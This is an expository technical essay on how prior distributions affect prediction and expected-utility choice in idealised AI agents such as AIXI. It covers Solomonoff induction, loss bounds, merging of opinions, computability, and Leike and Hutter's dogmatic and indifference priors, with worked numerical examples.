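# Priors for prediction and priors for utility maximisation in AI systems

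## What a prior is, and why prediction and choice both need one

A prior probability distribution, or prior for short, is the weight that a system gives to each hypothesis about the world before it sees any data. The notion comes from Bayesian statistics, and an AI system has two uses for it. To predict, the system needs a prior that turns past observations into a probability for the next one. To act, it needs a prior to compute which action has the highest expected utility. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Expected utility is the average of that number over the possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability.)

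One prior is often enough for both prediction and choice, since the calculation of expected utility takes predicted probabilities as its input. But an error too small to matter in a forecast can affect the very outcome that decides a choice, and then a system with an excellent record as a predictor chooses badly every time. The theory of idealised agents also separates prediction from choice. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn by trial and error in unknown environments, Leike (2016) describes intelligence as "learning + acting". On his account, learning means only observing data and needs no goal. He regards learning as solved in theory, given unlimited computing power, but considers how to act optimally an open question.

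### Hypotheses, posteriors and mixtures

A hypothesis ν, in the sense that matters here, is a complete recipe for probabilities. For every finite sequence of observations x it supplies the probability ν(x) that the world produces x. The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses to which the system gives some weight, and w(ν) is the weight of ν. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Averaging the hypotheses by their weights yields a single probability distribution, the mixture ξ:

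ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summing over all ν in the class.

Once the system has observed x, it replaces the old weights with new ones by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

The new weights are the posterior. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. If a hypothesis starts with zero weight, no data can raise it. Leike remarks that this is bad if the hypothesis is true.

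Both of the system's tasks now come down to averaging over hypotheses. The probability that the next observation is b is the average of ν(b | x), the probability that each hypothesis gives to b after x, with the posterior weights. The expected utility of an action is the average, with the same weights, of the expected utility that the action has under each hypothesis. (For this the hypotheses must also supply probabilities for what follows each action.) What data can do to such an average becomes clear on dividing Bayes' rule for one hypothesis ν by Bayes' rule for another, ρ:

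w(ν | x) / w(ρ | x) = [w(ν) / w(ρ)] · [ν(x) / ρ(x)].

The data affect only the last factor. The ratio of the prior weights always stays in the formula, so data alone determine neither the prediction nor the choice.

Suppose a machine either holds or breaks when somebody starts it. Starting it has a utility of +1 if it holds and −500 if it breaks, and leaving it off has a utility of 0. If p is the probability of a break, the expected utility of starting is (1 − p) − 500p = 1 − 501p, so starting is worthwhile only when p is below 1/501, or about 0.002. If the hypothesis class has two members, a pessimistic one with p = 0.01 and an optimistic one with p = 0.001, then starting has an expected utility of −4.01 under the pessimistic hypothesis and about +0.50 under the optimistic one.

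Now suppose two systems that differ only in their priors observe the same 100 starts, and the machine never breaks. The probability of this run is 0.366 under the pessimistic hypothesis and 0.905 under the optimistic one. The first system began with equal weights on the two hypotheses. After updating by Bayes' rule, it gives the pessimistic hypothesis a weight of 0.29, so its probability of a break at the next start is 0.0036 and its expected utility for starting is −0.80. It therefore leaves the machine off. The second system began with a weight of only 0.1 on the pessimistic hypothesis. Its updated weight is 0.04, its probability of a break is 0.0014 and its expected utility is +0.31, so it starts the machine.

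With more data, the systems would make the same choice. After 231 safe starts, even the system with equal weights would choose to start. But somebody else would have to make those starts, because that system will not make them itself if it counts only the pay-off of the next one.

Before any data come in, two people can both be impartial and still assign different probabilities, because they divide the possibilities differently. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Someone who first divides the possibilities into fruit and vegetables, then divides the fruit, and treats the two branches equally at each step will give the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. Someone who starts from a list of the three objects will give each of them 1/3.

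Sunehag and Hutter give a reason to doubt that an agent can avoid the problem by having no prior. They consider a decision maker who accepts or rejects bets, where the pay-off r of a bet depends on which hypothesis is true. They require that any positive multiple of an acceptable bet is acceptable, and so is the sum of two acceptable bets; that the agent is willing to accept a bet it cannot lose; and that it never rejects a sure gain. From this they prove that there are weights p such that the agent accepts every bet for which Σ p · r is positive and rejects every bet for which the sum is negative. The agent therefore bets as if it used these weights, even if it never wrote them down. The proof assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero along the list of hypotheses. Without that assumption, the weights may not form an ordinary probability distribution.

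### Program length, the universal prior and AIXI

The best-known proposal for choosing the weights gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can specify. The programs run on a reference machine, chosen from the universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. If the shortest program that specifies a computable hypothesis ν is K(ν) bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), so ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. Another reference machine would give different lengths, as another programming language would, and therefore different weights. The difference is limited because an interpreter program of fixed length lets one machine run the other's programs, but with a 100-bit interpreter the weights can still differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

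A universal prior is a prior that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 imagined feeding coin flips to a universal machine and asked how probable it was that the output would begin with a given sequence. Short programs turn up by chance more often than long ones, so this amounts to a mixture whose weights fall with program length. Prediction with that mixture is called Solomonoff induction. Leike connects it with Ockham's razor, because it favours simple hypotheses, and with a principle of Epicurus, because it discards no explanation that fits the data. Leike and Marcus Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), use a more general definition, which requires only that every weight be positive and that the weights sum to at most 1. They also observe that a universal prior remains universal if part of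 its weight, whether 1% or 99%, is moved onto any single hypothesis, so the definition rules out little besides weights of zero.

AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, which extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. At each step, the agent picks an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis here is a possible environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions. AIXI starts with a universal prior over environments, updates it by Bayes' rule, and follows the policy (the rule for choosing an action after each history) that has the highest expected total reward under the resulting mixture. The agent with the two-hypothesis machine does the same on a tiny scale. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense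 that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with the universal prior as weights. Other agents may well do better in a particular environment, so how much this optimality matters depends on how good the prior is. No program can compute AIXI exactly, and Leike advises reading it as a description of strong AI with the details left out, not as a plan for building one. Genewein and colleagues do, however, suggest viewing the pretraining of large models on internet-scale data as a bounded approximation of the universal predictor, to which the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning.

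In December 2011, lukeprog (2011) listed the choice of prior among the open problems in AI safety. *Open Problems Related to the Singularity (draft 1)*, written for the Singularity Institute, asked how an ideal agent with infinite computing power would choose an ideal prior. His guess was an "anthropic, non-Cartesian, higher-order-logic version of Solomonoff induction". An anthropic prior accounts for the fact that the agent could only have made observations where observers exist. A non-Cartesian prior treats the agent as part of the world it models, which AIXI cannot do because it is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses. Higher-order logic was meant to allow hypotheses that no program can compute. An expanded version of the list, *So You Want to Save the World*, argues for such a prior on the grounds that the AI's model of the world should be as accurate as possible, so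 that an AI with good goals succeeds in doing good things. This inference from accurate prediction to good action needs conditions that the list does not state.

### Prediction as a choice with a special pay-off

Formally, prediction is a kind of choice. In Sunehag and Hutter's presentation, a predictor announces the symbol with the lowest expected loss, where the loss depends on the announcement and on the symbol that comes next. The rule stays the same if we replace announcements with actions. So any problem that arises in moving from prediction to action must come from the loss or from the circumstances in which the system incurs it.

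The usual loss for a system that announces probabilities is log loss, −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the system gave to what then happened. If it announces an outcome as certain, its loss is zero if it is right and infinite if it is wrong. If it gives each side of a coin a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 nats whichever way the coin lands. A system minimises its expected loss by announcing the probabilities it holds. If it announces others, the expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the announced probabilities match the held ones and positive otherwise.

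Go back to the machine and suppose that 0.01 is the right probability of a break, while the system predicts 0.001. The expected extra loss is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats per trial,

about a fiftieth of the cost of a coin flip. The way this loss is spread over the trials makes it harder still to notice. In the 99% of trials in which the machine holds, the wrong prediction scores better than the right one, by 0.009 nats. Only when the machine breaks does it fall behind, by 2.3 nats. With probability 0.366 the first 100 trials contain no break at all, and then the wrong predictor has led from beginning to end. The same error moves the expected utility of starting the machine from −4.01 to +0.50. The choice flips, and the system pays an average of 4.01 for every start.

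Prediction and choice differ in more than the size of the stakes. Predicting under log loss, in its textbook setting, is also unusually forgiving, for two reasons. First, the system always gets feedback. Whatever probability it announced, it sees whether the machine broke and can work out the loss from any other announcement, whereas a system that leaves the machine off learns nothing about what starting it would have done. Second, the forecast does not affect whether the machine breaks, while an action is meant to affect what happens.

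Log loss also depends only on observations. Two hypotheses might give the same probabilities to every reading on the machine's control panel, even though under one of them the machine is slowly poisoning the building. A predictor of panel readings can treat them as one hypothesis, but someone deciding whether to run the machine has to weigh them separately.

Finally, a bad action can leave an agent unable to learn or try again, whereas a bad forecast does not prevent the next one from being good. Leike contrasts video games, the standard test for learning agents when he wrote, with the physical world. An agent that loses an Atari game can play it again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from the fall. He concludes that an agent must avoid some mistakes without any training examples, and notes that humans have reflexes and upbringing for that purpose. Without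 these or any examples, an agent can rely only on its prior.

### From predictive error to lost utility

Whether accurate prediction guarantees good choice depends on how one measures accuracy. The useful measure here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If one distribution gives a probability of 0.01 to a break and the other gives it 0.001, the distance between them is 0.009.

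Let μ be the true environment and ξ the distribution by which the system chooses. For a given action, both give probabilities to the possible outcomes; let D be the total variation distance between them, and let R be the range of the utility function U, its highest value minus its lowest. Then

|expected U under μ − expected U under ξ| ≤ R · D.

Leike states this for quantities between 0 and 1, and rescaling extends it to any finite range. To prove it, we can rescale U to run from 0 to 1. The difference between the two expectations is then a sum over outcomes, where each term is μ's probability for the outcome minus ξ's, multiplied by the outcome's utility. The sum is largest when U is 1 wherever μ gives more probability than ξ, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the difference between the probabilities μ and ξ give to the event that U is 1, which by definition is at most D. Swapping μ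 and ξ covers the case in which the difference is negative.

Suppose that, for every available action, expected utility under ξ differs from expected utility under the true distribution μ by at most ε. The system picks the action with the highest expected utility under ξ, though another action may be best under μ. At worst, the expected utility under ξ is ε too low for the best action and ε too high for the chosen one. Since the chosen action still scores at least as high under ξ, choosing by ξ instead of μ loses at most 2ε in expected utility.

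For the action of starting the machine, R is 501 and D is 0.009, so the inequality limits the error to 501 × 0.009 = 4.51. The actual error, the difference between −4.01 and +0.50, is also 4.51. It equals the bound because the only two outcomes lie at the two ends of the utility scale. In general, the loss is guaranteed to be at most twice the bound, which is 9.02 here. The system loses 4.01 per start, less than half of that maximum, mainly because it makes no error about leaving the machine off.

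Results about predictors, including the convergence bounds for universal priors, are usually stated in log loss. Pinsker's inequality converts log loss into a bound on D, which is at most the square root of half the expected extra log loss. For the machine, 0.014 nats gives a D of at most 0.084 and an error in utility of at most 42, which is too loose a bound to help decide whether to start it. To guarantee the right choice this way from log loss alone, the extra loss would have to be below 0.00013 nats per trial, roughly a hundredth of its actual value. The guarantee is cautious, since the choice actually flips at about 0.008 nats. But because of the square root, if the range of U grows tenfold, the extra log loss has to shrink a hundredfold to give the same guarantee, and a tighter calculation for this one example would not change that.

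The inequality holds under three conditions, and an agent can violate each of them while its predictions look excellent.

An agent's predictions have to be accurate for every available action. The agent can predict the results of the actions it has taken perfectly and still be wrong by any amount about the others, and a single overrated action can determine its choice. An agent that plans ahead chooses among policies rather than single actions, so *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Tor Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines total variation distance for an environment combined with a policy, over a chosen number of future steps. The number of action sequences to predict grows quickly with the length of the plan. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row give 1,024 possible sequences, and the agent sees the results of only one.

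U has to be bounded. Much of the theory of AIXI assumes this, with rewards between 0 and 1. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, R is infinite, and anything less than perfect accuracy gives no guarantee.

U also has to be a function of what the system predicts. AIXI meets this condition by construction, because the reward is part of what the agent observes and therefore predicts. A utility function about the state of the world may not meet it. If the system predicts only what a control panel shows, but the utility depends on whether the air in the building is safe to breathe, D can be zero while the expected utility is wrong by the full range of U.

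## What prediction demands of a prior

To predict well, a prior only needs to give the true environment μ some positive weight. The mixture's predictions then approach those of someone who knew μ from the start. Its total extra error has a finite bound that depends only on that weight, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The limit on total log loss

The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), none of them negative, and one of these terms is w(μ) · μ(x). So for every sequence of observations x,

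ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x).

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives his bounds from this property, known as dominance. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w(μ)).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations, each given the ones before. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so −ln ξ(x) is the mixture's total log loss along x, and −ln μ(x) is the total log loss of an informed predictor that knows μ. The mixture's total exceeds the informed predictor's by at most ln(1/w(μ)), however long the sequence. Averaging over the sequences that μ produces gives the usual bound of ln(1/w(μ)) on the expected excess log loss summed over all time. The expected excess at each step is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so later steps cannot offset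 the excess from earlier ones.

Suppose the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long, so its weight is 2 to the power −100. The limit on ξ's total expected excess log loss is then 100 · ln 2, or 69.3 nats, the same as the log loss from predicting 100 flips of a fair coin. By Pinsker's inequality, each step on which the total variation distance between ξ and μ exceeds 0.1 adds more than 2 · 0.1² = 0.02 nats. The expected number of such steps in the whole future is therefore at most 69.3/0.02, or about 3,500. For distances above 0.01, the limit is a hundred times higher, about 350,000 steps.

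When μ is deterministic, the mistakes can be counted more simply. Suppose the system always predicts the symbol to which the mixture ξ assigns the highest probability. Whenever it is wrong, ξ gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ's probability for the sequence so far at least halves. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2 to the power −100, so the system makes at most 100 mistakes in total. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same order of magnitude, putting the number of errors on a deterministic sequence at roughly the length of the sequence's shortest description.

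Solomonoff published a first bound of this kind 14 years after his original proposal. As Hutter recounts in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, it limited the total squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, but gave no satisfactory limit on how many more errors the mixture would make than the informed predictor. Hutter's later bounds cover errors and also any decision whose loss lies between 0 and 1. If D is the total excess log loss and L is the total expected loss of a decision maker who knows μ, then somebody who decides by the mixture loses at most

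D + √(4LD + D²)

more than that. For the 100-bit environment, an informed loss of 10,000 allows an excess of about 1,740, or 17%. With an informed loss of a million, the allowed excess is about 16,700, which is only 1.7%.

Hutter assumes that μ is in the hypothesis class, that losses are bounded and that the decision does not influence the environment. The machine from the previous section fits these assumptions if somebody else starts it every day and the system only decides whether to bet on the outcome, at +1 if the machine holds and −500 if it breaks. If the pessimistic hypothesis (a break probability of 0.01) is true, the system that gave it a weight of 0.1 has a total excess log loss of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. It bets wrongly only when its own probability of a break is below 1/501, and each such day adds at least 0.0081 nats to that loss in expectation. So it should expect at most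 about 280 wrong bets, losing an average of 4.01 on each. If the true hypothesis were instead a 100-bit hypothesis in a universal prior, the limit would be about 8,500 wrong bets. In both cases the system sees how the machine behaved even on the days when it did not bet.

### Changing the reference machine

The bound depends on the reference machine because program lengths do, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. The shortest program for μ is longer on machine A than on machine B by at most c bits, where c is the length of an interpreter that lets A run B's programs. Sunehag and Hutter state the same fact for mixtures. The mixture based on A gives every sequence at least 2^−c times the probability that the mixture based on B gives it.

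A 50-bit translator adds at most 50 · ln 2 = 34.7 nats. For the 100-bit environment, the total limit rises from 69.3 to 104 nats, and the limit on steps with an error above 0.1 rises from about 3,500 to 5,200. These increases stay the same however long the system keeps predicting.

The choice of machine can still decide what the system predicts today. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "all zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones forever". On machine A the first takes 10 bits and the second takes 30, while on machine B the lengths are reversed. After ten zeros, a system that uses A gives odds of about a million to one that the next symbol is 0, and a system that uses B gives the same odds for 1. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and the ten observations fit both hypotheses. If the next symbol is 0, the system using B incurs a log loss of 13.9 nats, drops the wrong hypothesis and agrees with the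 other system from then on. The invariance theorem has no counterpart for agents, whose first mistake may be irreversible.

### When the errors come

If the prior gives the true distribution μ positive weight, the total loss is finite, but the bound does not determine when the errors occur. Suppose μ is deterministic, and a rival hypothesis agrees with it for a million steps and then predicts the opposite. If the rival began with four times the weight of μ, it still has four times the weight after those million steps, because the data fit both equally well. The mixture then gives the actual next outcome a probability of about 0.2. The loss at that step is 1.6 nats, a small part of the total the bound allows, and it would be the same even if that step mattered more than all the others together.

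The limit on future losses shrinks as evidence for the true hypothesis μ comes in. Applying the same proof to the posterior shows that, after data x, the expected excess log loss from then on is at most ln(1/w(μ | x)). This limit is about 0.69 nats when the posterior weight of μ is 0.5, and about 0.01 nats when it is 0.99. But a system that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can't calculate the limit. In the example with the late rival, the posterior weight of μ stays at 0.2 or less for the whole million steps, which can't be inferred from the good prediction record.

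### Merging of opinions

The bound on log loss concerns the next observation. An agent making a long plan needs probabilities for what happens over many steps, and a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 covers the infinite future. Let P and Q be probability distributions over infinite sequences, and suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If both are updated on the same data, then with probability one under Q, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire remaining future goes to zero.

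QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves the theorem by tracking the ratio Q(x)/P(x) as the data x grow. Under P, the ratio's expected next value always equals its present value, and a non-negative quantity with this property converges to a limit. Under Q, the limit is almost surely positive. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, P and Q must assign nearly the same probabilities to all future events, since any event on which they disagreed would change the ratio again.

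A mixture ξ satisfies the condition for each of its members μ, because ξ dominates μ and so any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. ξ therefore merges with each member. Two systems with different priors also merge with each other if their mixtures dominate each other, as all universal mixtures do.

Merging can be slow. In an example from the QuantEcon lecture, two people watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts with a probability of 0.11 for heads and the other with 0.89, and both have priors spread over all possible biases. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. That distance shrinks roughly as 5.85 divided by the square root of the number of flips, so bringing it down to 0.01 would take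 more than 300,000 flips. QuantEcon adds that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not strictly cover this case, because both priors give probability zero to any one exact bias. The merging follows from a separate theorem about posteriors for a fixed bias.

Without absolute continuity, merging can fail completely. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Both consider every finite run of flips possible, but no run changes either person's belief about the coin. They always disagree about whether heads will make up less than half of all flips in the long run, so the distance between their beliefs stays at 1.

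A weaker form of agreement requires good forecasts only of the near future, and only at almost all times. Lehrer and Smorodinsky introduced it in *Compatible Measures and Merging* as "almost weak merging". Suppose a predictor is right about everything except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it assigns probability one half to something that is certain to happen. It makes this mistake forever, but only 20 times in the first million steps. Because the mistakes become so rare, the predictor still satisfies almost weak merging, and its average excess loss goes to zero.

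### If the truth is outside the class

Nothing in the proof of dominance requires the data to come from the hypothesis in question. For every member ν of the class and every sequence x, whatever produced it,

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w(ν)).

The regret bound for mixtures guarantees that a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any member by at most the logarithm of one over that member's weight. This holds even for the member that turns out to be best, without anyone having to identify it in advance. For example, if a mixture gives 1,000 forecasters equal weight and the best of them loses 0.3 nats a day, then over 10,000 days that forecaster loses 3,000 nats and the mixture loses at most 3,006.9.

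The guarantee is relative to the best hypothesis in the class, so the mixture can still predict badly if every hypothesis does. Suppose the class consists of the two coins above, with equal weights, and the actual sequence alternates strictly between heads and tails. Over each pair of flips, both hypotheses and the mixture lose ln(9/2), an average of 0.75 nats per flip. The mixture's regret is zero after every pair, but it does worse than a forecaster who always assigns probability one half and loses 0.69 nats per flip. The mixture never learns to predict the alternation, because no hypothesis in the class describes it. A learned model of limited capacity has the same problem whenever none of the functions it can represent matches the world.

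Widening the class makes it more likely to contain the truth, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that each unnecessary hypothesis takes weight from the useful ones, since the weights must add up to one, and so raises the bound. They recommend the smallest class that still contains the truth. If that class is continuous, like the set of all possible biases of a coin, no single hypothesis has positive weight and dominance fails as stated. Under mild smoothness conditions, however, the mixture still dominates a small neighbourhood of the truth. The total excess then grows without bound, but only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so the average excess per observation still goes to zero.

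### How long the long run is

A description of 100 bits is tiny. If the shortest description of the environment takes a million bits (about 125 kilobytes), the bound is 693,000 nats, which allows nearly 35 million steps with an error above 0.1. On a sequence of zeros and ones, a system that ignores the data and always assigns a probability of one half loses ln 2 (about 0.69) nats per symbol, so after n steps it is at most n · ln 2 nats behind the informed predictor. The bound for a K-bit hypothesis is K · ln 2 nats, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over ignoring the data until a system has made more than K predictions, and many systems will stop before then.

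*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* says that the data eventually outweigh any non-zero prior, but that the prior can matter a great deal in short-term applications. In practice, a good prior helps in this early period by giving a high weight to something close to the truth. Hutter reports that the loss bounds are tight for some classes and weights, so any improvement needs further assumptions about the class, the weights or the losses.

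### Computability and Neth's dilemma

No program can compute the universal prior. Finding the shortest program that outputs a given sequence requires knowing which shorter programs will never output it, and some of these run forever without giving any sign that they will. A program can produce estimates of the universal predictor's probabilities that converge to the right values, but it cannot compute how far off its current estimates are.

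An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that every computable substitute for the universal mixture fails on some regular sequence. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, there is a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs whichever symbol it gives the lower probability of coming next. This "diagonal" sequence is perfectly regular, since a program generates it. But the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2 to the power −n, and the whole sequence a probability of zero. The program is hardly longer than the predictor. For a predictor of one megabyte, it takes a little over eight million bits. The exact universal mixture would make at most about that many mistakes on the sequence and then none.

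The philosopher Sven Neth drew a dilemma from this in 2022. When critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary reference machine, its defenders usually reply that all universal priors converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute it, defenders reply that one can use computable approximations. Neth argues that each reply undercuts the other. Let p and p′ be two computable approximations. Each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, but p may well give positive probability to the diagonal sequence of p′. Then p is not absolutely continuous with respect to p′, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer applies. A generalisation of the theorem implies that, under p, there is a positive probability that the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. Defenders can therefore keep the guarantee of convergence only by accepting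 a prior that no system can use. Agreeing on a reference machine would not solve the problem, because there are different ways to approximate the same universal prior.

One possible answer is that the system's real prior is the universal one, and the approximation is only a tool for working out what that prior implies. Neth doubts that a physical system can have an uncomputable prior at all. The doubt seems justified for prediction and choice, because the system's predictions and actions depend on the numbers it computes. Two systems with different approximations will therefore behave differently, even if they approximate the same prior.

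One could also admit only approximations that agree on which sequences have probability zero. Neth objects that this rules out some computable sequences in advance, whereas the universal prior was attractive because it ruled out none. The objection is correct, but the loss can be modest. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is computable and divides the weight of each program by the time the program takes to run. If a 100-bit program needs n² steps to output n symbols, then over a million symbols the speed prior loses at most 69.3 nats for the program's length and 27.6 for its running time. It gives no useful guarantee for sequences that take exponentially long to compute, and its own diagonal sequence must be among those that no program can generate in polynomial time. A system with ordinary computing resources could hardly have predicted these sequences anyway. Still, using the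 speed prior means assuming, before seeing the data, that the world is predictable in reasonable time.

The regret bound suggests another answer, which gives up universality but keeps most of its use for prediction. A system that cannot decide between p and p′ can average them with equal weights. The average is computable, and on any sequence its total log loss exceeds that of the better of the two by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 1,000 candidate approximations, the bound rises to 6.9 nats. The average still has a diagonal sequence of its own, so Neth's conclusion holds against anyone who claims to have a prior free of substantive assumptions. Subjective Bayesians never claimed to have one, and Neth grants that his argument raises no new problem for them.

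## Actions the agent never tries

The guarantees for prediction assume a system that sees every outcome, whatever it does. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never get the data to correct a mistaken belief about actions it never tries.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

The value of a policy is its expected total reward from now on, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI calculates values under its mixture ξ, which may differ from those in the true environment μ. Hutter proved in 2005 that this difference goes to zero with probability one for the policy AIXI follows.

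Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, reduce results of this kind to sequence prediction. They consider an outside observer who forecasts the agent's actions, observations and rewards. For a fixed policy, each possible environment defines a probability distribution over histories, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the observer's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Accurate forecasts of the rewards then give an accurate estimate of the policy's value.

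The argument does not cover actions that the policy avoids. Two environments can assign the same probabilities to everything that happens under the agent's policy but differ completely in what would follow an action it never takes. In that case, the agent's data do not change the ratio of the two environments' weights.

An agent can leave an action untried even with a sensible prior, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. The agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent's prior puts a weight of 1/2 on "forever" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) on each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …, so the weight on i = 0 is 1/4. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for never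 trying it, so the agent should try it.

But suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward. The posterior weight of "never" is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most (102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent takes the certain 1/2 from then on. If the other action starts to give reward at step 150, the agent gets half the reward it could after that, even though its forecast of its own reward is exactly right at every step. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop trying the action, and by the agent's own prior it is, because that prior gave a start after step 100 a probability of only 1/204.

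### The dogmatic prior

With a worse prior, the agent may never explore at all. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. From the first deviation onwards, it pays 0 for ever. (Their hypothesis class is slightly wider than the computable environments and includes ξ itself, so ν belongs to it too.) The dogmatic prior is the one behind the mixture

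ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

It is still universal, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight. Now suppose the agent has followed π so far, and call its history h. Since ν(h) = ξ(h), the posterior weight of ν is

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1+ε),

and no history that follows π can change it.

For ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.990 and ξ a weight of 0.0099. A deviation yields no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most 0.0099. Following π has the same value under both. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, where 1 is the maximum possible. A single deviation that yielded any reward would reduce the weight of ν to zero, but the agent never deviates.

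The change of prior would have little effect on a predictor. Leike and Hutter calculate that the interpreter that runs the original reference machine's programs on the dogmatic one is −log₂ ε bits long, rounded up, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. By the invariance theorem, 7 bits add at most 4.9 nats to a predictor's total log loss over the entire future. On histories that follow π, the forecasts under ξ' and ξ are even identical. A longer interpreter makes the agent's problem worse. With 100 bits, ε can be as small as 10⁻³⁰, and the agent then stays with π even if it expects almost no reward from it.

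One can make AIXI imitate any computable policy π by choosing a small enough ε. Because of discounting, only a limited number of early steps matter much, and over those steps the agent does exactly what π does. So for every computable policy, there is a universal prior with which AIXI earns almost the same reward as that policy in every environment.

In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent announces the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 each time it is right. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. AIXI with a prior dogmatic about π also averages 1/3, even though it learns the sequence, since each reward reveals what the bit was and, by on-policy convergence, the agent comes to forecast its rewards correctly. When π gives the wrong bit, the agent ends up nearly certain that the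 bit is wrong but announces it anyway, because it assigns a 99% probability to losing all future rewards if it announces the right one.

The construction works for Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, if their hypothesis class contains environments that react to the agent's actions and the prior weights are unrestricted. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown average rewards, a dogmatic prior can keep it on any arm that gives some reward, however small. But Leike and Hutter name two exceptions.

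If AIXI maximises only the next reward (a horizon of 1), it succeeds at sequence prediction. Whenever π would announce a wrong bit, the expected reward from following it is close to zero, so the agent loses nothing by announcing the other bit. Once it does so, the reward it receives refutes ν.

The other exception is a hypothesis class that contains only ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and in an ergodic one the agent can get from any state to any other. Restricting the class this way assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, so it excludes ν, where the reward is 0 forever after one wrong step. If the agent's effective horizon (the stretch of the future that carries nearly all the weight in its total reward) also grows without limit, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges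 to the best possible value.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior under which an agent has no preferences. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. On the prior's reference machine, every program begins with a key of m bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All keys have the same weight, so whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions reaches the environment with the same weight. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

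This is less troubling than the dogmatic prior, because such a machine also makes prediction worse. The interpreter is now m bits long, and Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, Solomonoff induction is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors either. The result also fails if the agent lives longer than the lifetime the key was matched to. The dogmatic prior needs only 7 bits and works for agents with an unlimited future.

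### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

These priors undermine a well-known measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest score of any policy.

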